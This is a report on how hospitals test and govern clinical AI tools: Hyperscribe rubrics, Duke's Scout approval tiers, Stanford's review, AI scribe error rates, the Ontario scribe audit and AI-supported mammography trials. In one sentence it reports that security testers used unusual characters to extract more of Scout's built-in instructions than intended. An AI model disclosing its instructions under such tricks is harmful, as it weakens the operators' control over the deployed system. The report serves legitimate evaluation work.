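The rubrics let Canvas test new versions of Hyperscribe without asking the clinicians again. It ran seven versions on all 823 cases, with ten notes per case. The first was a baseline. In the next three, Canvas tried new prompts (the written instructions to the model), guardrails and data formats, but the median score stayed between 83% and 84%. The fifth version used newer language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the median rose to 95%, where it stayed for the last two.

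The biggest gain therefore came from a change in the suppliers' models, and a future change could just as well make the notes worse. Even in the last three versions, a quarter of the notes scored about 81% or less, so a hospital would want to read the lowest-scoring notes before trusting a median of 95%.

Canvas also collected 107 comments from clinicians who used Hyperscribe on real patients between September and December 2025. The most common complaint, made in 42 comments, was that the software failed to produce proper chart entries, often because the treatment plan was too short. The engineers changed how the software detected instructions in the conversation and let clinicians customise the prompts. Complaints about short plans almost stopped after a release in November.

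Eight comments were about statements attributed to the wrong person. In one case, a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems and the note recorded them as hers. The engineers traced this to a vague prompt, rewrote it to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. The number of such comments then dropped to two.

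Over the three months, the share of comments that reported an error fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. Canvas presents this as evidence that its oversight system works. The fixes probably did help, but these are shares of comments rather than visits, so they don't measure how often errors occurred. Clinicians who gave up on Hyperscribe would also have stopped complaining about it. And the percentages count all complaints equally, although one patient's data contaminating another's could do far more harm than a short plan. The paper lists such contamination, with no known cause, among the issues that needed longer investigation.

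Technical monitoring covers failures that the software can detect by itself. During the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, usually because the language model had returned its output in the wrong format. Automatic retries fixed most of these errors, and 99.6% of attempts eventually produced a note. That figure doesn't measure whether the notes were correct. The logs are more useful for investigating mistakes in the notes because they record what happened at each stage, so an engineer can see whether a wrong diagnosis came from the transcript or from a later step.

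The computing for all this cost about $25,000, and each new version costs about $3,600 to test. The clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics, roughly half a working year for one person. A large hospital could do this for one important tool but probably not for dozens.

### How Duke decides what to approve

Duke began by testing Scout in a randomised trial across seven specialties in late 2025. Clinicians did tasks both with and without Scout. They finished 38% faster with it, and their answers met the preset standard for being no worse in accuracy, completeness and relevance. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found nothing invented. By the formula given earlier for cases with no errors, up to 1.6% of its claims could still be invented, or more if errors cluster in certain patients.

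A security review followed from January to April 2026. Testers tried and failed to get information about one patient through another's record, but they found other weaknesses. For example, a trick with unusual characters revealed more of Scout's built-in instructions than Duke intended. In July, Duke offered Scout to 8,306 accounts but required each user to take a course of about 11 minutes first.

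Users can save a request and share it with colleagues. Yeh and colleagues explain that the evidence Duke asks for depends on how many people will use the saved request.

| Users | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The author alone | None beyond the approval of Scout itself; the author checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least 5 patient cases |
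| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety also assessed; teaching material; results sent to the central team |
| Everyone eligible | Governance approval, with continuing automated checks of facts and consistency |

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Playbook Appendix of Tools* provides a worksheet for scoring each quality from 0 to 10. It defines each score so that different reviewers should arrive at the same number.

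Requiring more evidence as more people rely on a request makes sense, but the thresholds in the table are low. Five flawless cases are compatible with a failure rate of 45%, and thirty flawless runs with one of nearly 10%. That rate may be acceptable for a request that lists past appointments but not for one that lists drug doses. The thresholds, however, depend on the number of users rather than on the harm an error would do. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

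Most use of Scout falls outside the upper stages. Users had saved 752 requests by the end of the study, and Duke had approved two of them for the whole health system. Four out of five tasks used no saved request. For those tasks, the only check on each answer is the clinician who reads it. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports that Stanford's chief information officer, Michael Pfeffer, doesn't expect physicians to check every summary.

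In April 2026, testing caught a dangerous error before it reached patients. Clinicians evaluating a request that drafts discharge summaries found that Scout sometimes misread doses described in sentences and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the request so that Scout copies medication information word for word and never calculates a dose. Duke later added this rule to the instructions Scout follows for all users.

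Another fault, discovered in May, was that Scout's record search could fail halfway through and leave the model to write an answer without evidence. Scout now checks for evidence immediately before it writes, and two automatic tests confirm that this check works before each release.

A third change was meant to save money. Searching a patient's whole history cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days, so Duke replaced the "all-time" option with a two-year window. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand. But if a doctor accepts the two-year window, Scout will miss a drug reaction mentioned only in a five-year-old note, and its answer may still look complete. Duke would need to test for such omissions separately, because an answer can be faithful to the notes it used and still leave out the reaction.

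### Stanford's review, and whether staff can handle the extra work

Stanford reviews AI tools before launch using a framework called FURM, for Fair Useful Reliable Models. The framework is part of a wider process, set up in 2023, that sorts tools by risk and determines how the hospital will monitor them. Shah and colleagues at Stanford describe three kinds of monitoring, which check whether the software runs without faults, its output stays accurate, and it brings the intended benefit. Stanford also does an ethics assessment of some tools, asking the people affected about benefits, risks and burdens and considering whether to notify patients.

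Stanford's ChatEHR runs seven automations, which apply the same instructions to many records, for example to find patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each new automation, clinicians agree on the right answers for a set of test cases, and staff rerun the set when the language model changes. Stanford cannot do this for the chat window because nobody knows in advance what a doctor will ask. Instead, it samples conversations for errors and collects users' ratings, although only about 5% of users leave any.

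The early pilots showed why each task needs its own test. Two thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only an eighth of the draft shift summaries for nurses were. In the chat window's pilot, summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each. Stanford executives saw the pilot's results in August 2025 and approved the chat window for the whole organisation. Stanford asked users to watch a video that stressed the need to verify answers.

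The "useful" part of the framework includes checking whether staff can handle the work a tool creates, which accuracy tests don't measure. Pfeffer's example is software that analyses heart ultrasounds. He wants Stanford to calculate, before launch, how many more cardiologists it would need.

Suppose such software reads 400 scans a week and flags 5% of them for a specialist, which is 20 patients. If the clinic has 12 free appointments a week, the queue grows by 8 patients a week. After half a year, 208 people are waiting, and a newly flagged patient will wait more than 17 weeks. If a quarter of the flags are correct, 52 of the people waiting have the disease, but the clinic does not know which ones.

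The hospital could hire staff, or it could raise the threshold until the software flagged only 3% of scans, which would match the 12 appointments but miss some patients who are ill. It should be especially careful about running the software on old scans. A year's worth would add 1,040 patients at once, enough to fill the clinic's free appointments for 87 weeks. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia had this problem with software that searches the past year's MRI scans for possible neurological conditions. Its chief digital officer, Luis Taveras, said that the team was not big enough for the number of patients the software found.

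The calculation also has to include the steps in between. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist at Penn Medicine, pointed out that a patient flagged by one heart test may need an ultrasound first, which has its own waiting list.

Software that saves staff time may still not get patients the care they need. ChatEHR's hospice automation screens about 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients, which saves staff 18 to 20 hours of reading a day. But only 20% of the patients whom staff confirm as suitable get a referral to inpatient hospice care, which a test of accuracy would not have shown.

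### Approving updates

Test results apply only to the version the hospital tested, and assistants that read patient records change often. Duke's rule about doses, for instance, changed Scout for everyone, including users whose saved requests had already passed testing. Xu and colleagues want hospitals to identify which other tools depend on the changed part before they release a change like this.

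Software that hasn't changed can also become less accurate because of *data drift*, which means changes in the patients, the scanners or the way staff write notes. Stanford checks for such changes by periodically extracting some test patients' records again and comparing them with the original copies.

Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden developed a set of rules for these decisions, called AEGIS, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports that AEGIS measures each retrained model against criteria fixed in advance. The model is then approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review, or rejected. A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use needs attention.

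The alarm is separate because rejecting an update does not make the old version safe. For example, a hospital might buy new scanners and find that its tumour-outlining software works less well. The maker retrains the model, but the new version fails on children's scans, so it is rejected under the rules. Without the alarm, the hospital would keep using software that no longer worked well on anyone. The alarm means someone has to decide whether to restrict the old version or stop using it.

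The Karolinska team tested AEGIS on a model that detects sepsis in intensive care records and on one that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The tests produced each type of decision. The sepsis test used historical records, so it could not show whether the rules make patients safer. AEGIS has no legal authority to approve anything, and manufacturers and regulators keep their responsibilities.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes planned changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. A hospital whose record reader is not a medical device would have to write its own rules for updates.

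Rules like those in AEGIS need a measure of performance, such as Canvas's rubrics or Stanford's question set for an assistant that reads patient records. Both become outdated as medical practice changes, and a fixed set of questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have memorized the answers. Cahoon and colleagues had their software write a new set from admissions two years later, without further help from clinicians, and it was still difficult for the models. But physicians had judged only 84% of the original questions clinically relevant, so a hospital should have clinicians review a sample of the new ones before it uses the scores to approve an update.

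## AI scribes and drafted messages: the administrative uses

A doctor can check an ambient scribe's draft more easily than a software summary of a chart, because she remembers the conversation it describes. Partly for that reason, people tend to class the scribe as an administrative use, meaning one that produces paperwork or messages and is not meant to decide diagnosis or treatment. Scribes have spread quickly. About 5,000 doctors in Ontario use them, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*.

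### From the conversation to the signed note

Once the patient agrees, the doctor starts a recording and talks with her as usual. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation. A large language model then picks out what belongs in the record and arranges it as a note, with the patient's history, the findings and the plan. In principle, the doctor reads and corrects the draft before signing it, so the note is reviewed before anyone acts on it.

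Speech recognition software can get words wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking heart clinic, describes a draft in which the drug nebivolol had become "patient reports no fun". A doctor would probably notice that error before signing the note. A "do" that should be a "don't" is much easier to miss, as Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, pointed out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*.

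An AI scribe can write a bad note from a perfect transcript because its language model has to leave out most of the conversation. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* graded the transcripts and notes of six scribes separately. One scribe had an excellent transcript but only a good note, two had good transcripts and excellent notes, and all six left something out.

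The model may also add things nobody said. One of Andrews's patients remarked that she could try to eat more meat, and the draft described her as a vegetarian. At the Dutch-speaking clinic, a patient talked about past cancer, and the cardiologist's draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. Scribes can also attribute a fact to the wrong person, as when one listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A scribe that works from sound alone misses unspoken cues, such as a long hesitation before an answer.

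The last step depends on the doctor. If she finishes her notes in the evening, after seeing fifteen patients, she may no longer remember which dose the fourth one mentioned.

### How much time scribes save

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at UCLA Health randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to use one of two commercial scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Over two months, Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Physicians assigned to DAX spent 1.7% less time than the control group, a difference small enough to be chance.

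UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind these percentages. Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster. The scribe therefore saved about 23 seconds a note, or just under eight minutes in a day of 20 patients. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per note was probably larger when they did use them. The plausible ranges for the two products overlap, from a 1.8% to a 17.2% saving for Nabla and from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase in time for DAX, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is better.

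A second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, used the stepped-wedge design. Its 66 clinicians started using Abridge's scribe at different times, in three groups of 22. Over 24 weeks they wrote 71,487 notes, 38% of them with the scribe. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, they spent about 22 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes. The figure in UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, is 30 minutes. Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the highest 3% of daily figures, so a few very long evenings may have produced it.

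The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, including Mass General Brigham. Of these, 1,809 got a scribe, mostly because they had asked for one. Clinicians who want a scribe may differ from those who don't, so the researchers compared how each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

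For every 8 hours of scheduled patient time, documentation fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours among scribe users and rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours among the other clinicians. The two changes differ by 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. Adjusting for the number of visits, the month and stable differences between clinicians brought the estimated saving to 16 minutes, roughly 10%. The estimate assumes that without scribes both groups would have changed by the same amount. Their earlier trends were mostly similar, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

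Total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, or only 3%, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Scribe users also had about half a visit more per week than expected. Visits fell in both groups, but less among scribe users.

The benefit of an AI scribe also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes one emergency department's comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes. For adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

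All these studies count less time on notes as a benefit, but their timings cannot show whether doctors saved that time by signing drafts without reading them properly.

### Why burnout may fall more than the time saved suggests

In the UCLA trial, DAX users saved no measurable time, yet their scores on a burnout questionnaire improved about as much as those of Nabla users. On its scale of 10 to 50, where higher is better, DAX users gained 2.8 points over the control group and Nabla users gained 2.7. In Wisconsin, exhaustion and disengagement from work fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but professional fulfilment barely changed. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such small time savings are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout.

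The most likely explanation is that scribes reduce mental effort more than time. A doctor who types during a visit has to listen, write and think about the diagnosis at once. With a scribe she can look at the patient, and correcting a draft afterwards may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even if it takes nearly as long. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed 263 clinicians at six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. On ten-point scales, the mental load of writing notes improved by 2.6 points and the ability to give patients undivided attention improved by 2.1. The share of clinicians with burnout fell from 52% to 39%.

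Rotenstein and colleagues suggest another reason: clinicians may spend the saved minutes on work they find more worthwhile, such as following up test results. Their study didn't measure burnout or how clinicians used the time, so this is a guess.

Some of the improvement may not be due to the scribe. The six-system survey had no control group, its participants were volunteers, and 40% of those who enrolled did not complete both questionnaires. Clinicians who disliked the tool may have been more likely to drop out. The two randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but their participants knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they wanted may feel better about their work for a while. The UCLA researchers want larger trials to confirm the effect.

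### How often the drafts are wrong

Most of the trials were designed to measure time and wellbeing and checked correctness only lightly. The UCLA researchers asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. The average answer was 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, which corresponds to "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems. The Wisconsin team scored its notes with a quality questionnaire, and the averages ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5. A thorough, well-organised note with one wrong dose could still score well on most items in such a questionnaire.

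In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) looked directly for errors in notes drafted by an AI scribe. At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians used the scribe for two months in 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day.

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18% |
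| Contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

The serious errors included a wrong dose in the treatment plan, a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it, and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes drafted during the pilot would have contained a serious error. The true number could be higher, since a physician who had forgotten part of a conversation would not notice that the draft omitted it.

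Physicians signed 15% of 960 notes without changing a word, according to editing data from the scribe's vendor. Signing a draft unchanged is not necessarily careless, since the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they checked. But the average share of words changed ranged from 2% for one physician to 69% for another. Personal style probably explains some of that gap, and differences in how closely they read the drafts may explain some of it too.

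A low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher one per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination. The original paper, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), has an author from Tortus AI, a London company.

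Doctors' own notes are also imperfect. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. A fair evaluation therefore compares a scribe's draft with what the doctor would have written, and the evidence conflicts on whether the draft is worse.

In a Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington, 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The raters did not know who or what had written each note, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale. However,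 in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) judged AI notes comparable in quality to physicians' notes, more thorough and better organised, but more prone to hallucination.

The Veterans study tested the scribes under difficult conditions. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the visits involved accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The humans may have had an easier task than usual, because they worked from a recording instead of from memory after a full clinic. Real clinics do have noise and accents, though, and the scribes were less consistent in those conditions. Andrews worries that patients who already face language barriers will get the worst notes.

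### The audit in Ontario

In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for purchase by doctors and clinics. The procurement agency had sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had judged the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, including the statement "no masses found" when nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

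These results hardly affected the approvals. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests dated from 2024, that scribes have improved since, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The responsible minister added that the errors came up in testing, not in real visits. Both are right that the audit does not measure how often today's scribes make errors in practice. But the test conditions may have favoured the vendors, because they produced the notes on their own premises and could have run each recording several times. They did have to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

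Relying on clinicians to review notes is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Ontario doctors had guidelines telling them to check their notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding such a confirmation, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) lists it among the audit's main proposals. This would make clear who is responsible for a note, but it would not show that anyone had read it, since a doctor in a hurry can tick a box without reading the note.

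### Whether paperwork is low risk

There is a good argument that the risk is low for an ordinary visit note. The doctor was present, she can correct the draft, and no treatment follows directly from it. An error can hurt someone only if she misses it and it then misleads a person who acts on the note. The UCLA physicians used their scribes in roughly 15,000 visits, and the researchers heard of one mild adverse event. That is reassuring about immediate harm but less so about delayed harm, because a two-month trial would miss the harm if an allergy left out of the record in November mattered the following summer.

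AI scribes can get important medical facts wrong. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated interviews about medication. Only 2% of the items were wrong, but in one of them the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes an English case in which an AI tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a form of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, although a scan report had ruled it out.

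The next doctor to open such a record has no reason to doubt it. A record reader like Duke's Scout would not help her, because it would repeat the error and link correctly to the signed note as its source. Nobody has counted how often this leads to harm. The overview *AI Scribes in Health Care* lists the effect on patients' outcomes among the major questions that research has not yet examined.

Notes also determine what a visit costs, because American insurers pay more for a complicated visit than a simple one and the note has to justify the charge. In the Wisconsin trial, diagnosis codes were more accurate with the scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each clinician with a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month at Medicare rates, or about $3.6 million a year across all 1,809 of them. They think the money came from more visits, from better notes that supported higher charges,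 or both.

A fuller note may let a doctor charge for work she did but would not have written down. But if a scribe invents a physical examination, an insurer could pay for one that never took place, and the revenue figures would look the same in either case. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, which describes the design of the Wisconsin trial, makes compliance with coding rules one of five parts of introducing a scribe. A hospital could do the same and have professional coders compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

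### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors. A clinician edits the draft and sends it, so the arrangement is nominally the same as for a scribe. Taylor and colleagues mention drafted replies alongside scribes as a way to reduce workload, and note that other researchers have raised concerns about these replies. The scribe trials did not test the safety of drafted replies.

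Some of these messages are paperwork. If a patient asks when the clinic opens, a wrong answer wastes her morning. But if she writes that she has felt dizzy since starting new blood pressure tablets, a drafted reply saying that this is common and usually passes is medical advice, even if the hospital bought the software as a messaging tool. The clinician reviewing the draft has her message and chart but has not just seen her in person. The draft may read well yet leave out that she should call the same day if she faints, and nothing on the screen shows the omission. Researchers have planted errors in drafts like this to test whether doctors catch them.

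### What makes an administrative use riskier

An AI scribe's draft is safest when the person reviewing it already knows what it should say. This is no longer the case when a colleague signs the note, when the doctor signs it days later, or when the draft is a reply to a patient the doctor has not seen. For these uses, a hospital should assume that review will catch fewer errors, and should test the drafts more thoroughly before launch.

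Risk also rises when a scribe's output is used for more than the note. Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe, for example, drafts prescriptions. If a doctor approves a drafted prescription without noticing a wrong dose, the error can go straight to the pharmacy, whereas the same error in a note causes harm only if someone relies on it. Allergy and medication lists need similar care because other software may use them to check new prescriptions. A hospital could require the doctor to confirm each prescription, allergy and medication entry separately instead of signing the whole draft at once.

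A scribe that suggests care does more than record it. Some of the Ontario scribes added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, so a product can suggest care without its maker intending it to. A scribe deliberately designed to do this may also count as a medical device under American law. The English health service is stricter, and since April 2025 has told its organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices in the lowest risk class.

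Errors in messages also leave less time for correction than errors in notes. A doctor can fix a note the next morning if nobody has relied on it, but a patient may follow the advice in a message within minutes. If software sent replies without a clinician's approval, a nurse who reviewed a sample at the end of the week would find any bad advice only after patients had taken it.

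## Breast screening with radiologists, eye screening without a doctor

In some American clinics, software examines photographs of diabetic patients' eyes and decides who should see a specialist, without a doctor looking at the photographs first. In Sweden's large trial of AI in breast screening, a radiologist still read every scan. Each tool screens for one disease in people who mostly don't have it, and each did well in its main trial, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why only one works without a doctor.

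### How the Swedish trial used the AI score

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, and European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes how each radiologist decides, without seeing the other's opinion, whether the scan is normal or the woman should come back for more tests. If they disagree, a third, more experienced radiologist sees both opinions and decides. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but nearly all of the work is reading normal scans, and many countries are short of radiologists.

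The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, Transpara marks suspicious areas in each view of the breast and scores the examination from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious finding. ScreenPoint calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations get each score.

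One radiologist read each scan that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. For 1,000 women, standard reading takes 2,000 readings. This rule takes 900 for the lower scores and 200 for the top tenth, or 1,100 in total. That is 45% fewer readings, close to the 44% reduction recorded in the trial.

The radiologists read the mammograms as usual, with suspicious findings marked by the software, and decided whom to recall, so they still reviewed the diagnosis before anyone acted on it. But the software assigned some scans to a single reader without anyone's approval, so in that narrow respect it was already autonomous.

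### What the trial found at screening

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the trial's three published analyses. The table shows their main results.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
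| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the early analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support recalled 22 of every 1,000 women instead of 20 and found 6.1 cancers instead of 5.1, so about half of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. The difference in cancers could still have been due to chance. In the full trial, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers, with a plausible range from 9% to 51%.

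The trial tested the marks on the images together with concentrating the second reader on the riskiest tenth, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The results also apply to programmes that start with two readers. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, radiologists in a study in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found 14% more cancers with AI support, but there was no second reading for AI to replace.

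### Why interval cancers are the important test

An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These cancers are typically more aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They are also the only way to find out what the readers missed. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the woman's result is recorded as normal, and the mistake is discovered only when she finds a lump. A programme could raise its detection rate by finding many slow-growing tumours and still miss the fast-growing ones that kill.

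The MASAI researchers therefore followed the women for two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 82 interval cancers in the AI group, 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and an expert panel's *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result that way.

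The MASAI trial was designed to test *non-inferiority*. In this kind of trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then check whether they can rule out anything worse. The MASAI team set that limit at 20%. The plausible range extended to 18% worse, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed.

With standard reading, 100,000 women would have about 176 interval cancers in two years. The trial's results are compatible with anything from about 60 fewer to about 32 more under the AI-supported method. A programme can reasonably conclude that it can drop the second reader for nine scans in ten and save 44% of the readings without making interval cancers much more common, but not that the software prevents them. The trial did not test dropping the remaining radiologist, since every woman had at least one. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said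 the study does not support replacing health professionals, according to AJMC.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it should be interpreted with caution. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. It was 80.5% with AI (6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women) and about 74% with standard reading (5.0 of 6.76). The researchers assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have had nearly the same number of tumours. Yet after two years doctors had diagnosed about 1.2 more per 1,000 women in the AI group.

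Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

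The European panel considers overdiagnosis the less likely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is some evidence against overdiagnosis, but small invasive tumours can also grow slowly. More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although the researchers report these counts only descriptively. Lång wants to study the same women in future screening rounds, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. If the software mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, later rounds should find fewer advanced cancers in the AI group.

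No method of reading will eliminate interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) but found none in the other 82, even though they knew the women were later diagnosed with cancer.

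### Taking the Swedish method elsewhere

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. Lång says starting is rather easy, since a hospital mostly has to connect the software to its existing systems. But a programme still needs to know whether the scores mean the same thing for its own machines and patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the live scans differed from the earlier ones and the researchers had to reset the threshold. A programme using Transpara could watch for this by tracking the share of scans that score 10. If the share fell from a tenth to a twentieth, half of the women who should have a second reader would no longer get one.

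Updates raise the same problem. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave the top score to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, and this was about the same as before.

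A single reader also has less protection against her own lapses. She may search a scan less carefully because the software found nothing on it. Researchers have tested this form of automation bias in separate experiments.

### An eye test that gives its own result

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment works well. People with diabetes should therefore have regular eye examinations. Fewer than half of American patients keep to the schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

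LumineticsCore, which its maker Digital Diagnostics formerly sold as IDx-DR, lets patients have their eyes examined at the clinic where they already go for their diabetes. A member of staff photographs each eye twice. Within seconds, one part of the software checks whether the pictures are sharp and well lit and show the right area. If they aren't, the operator retakes them, and after repeated failures the software recommends drops to widen the pupils. Another part then looks for signs of diabetic eye disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines what it finds into a result.

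The software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy or that she does not. If the pictures remain too poor, it gives no diagnosis. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to make this diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images, which made it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

The trial behind that decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff operated the cameras after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and retinal scans of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without relying on the software.

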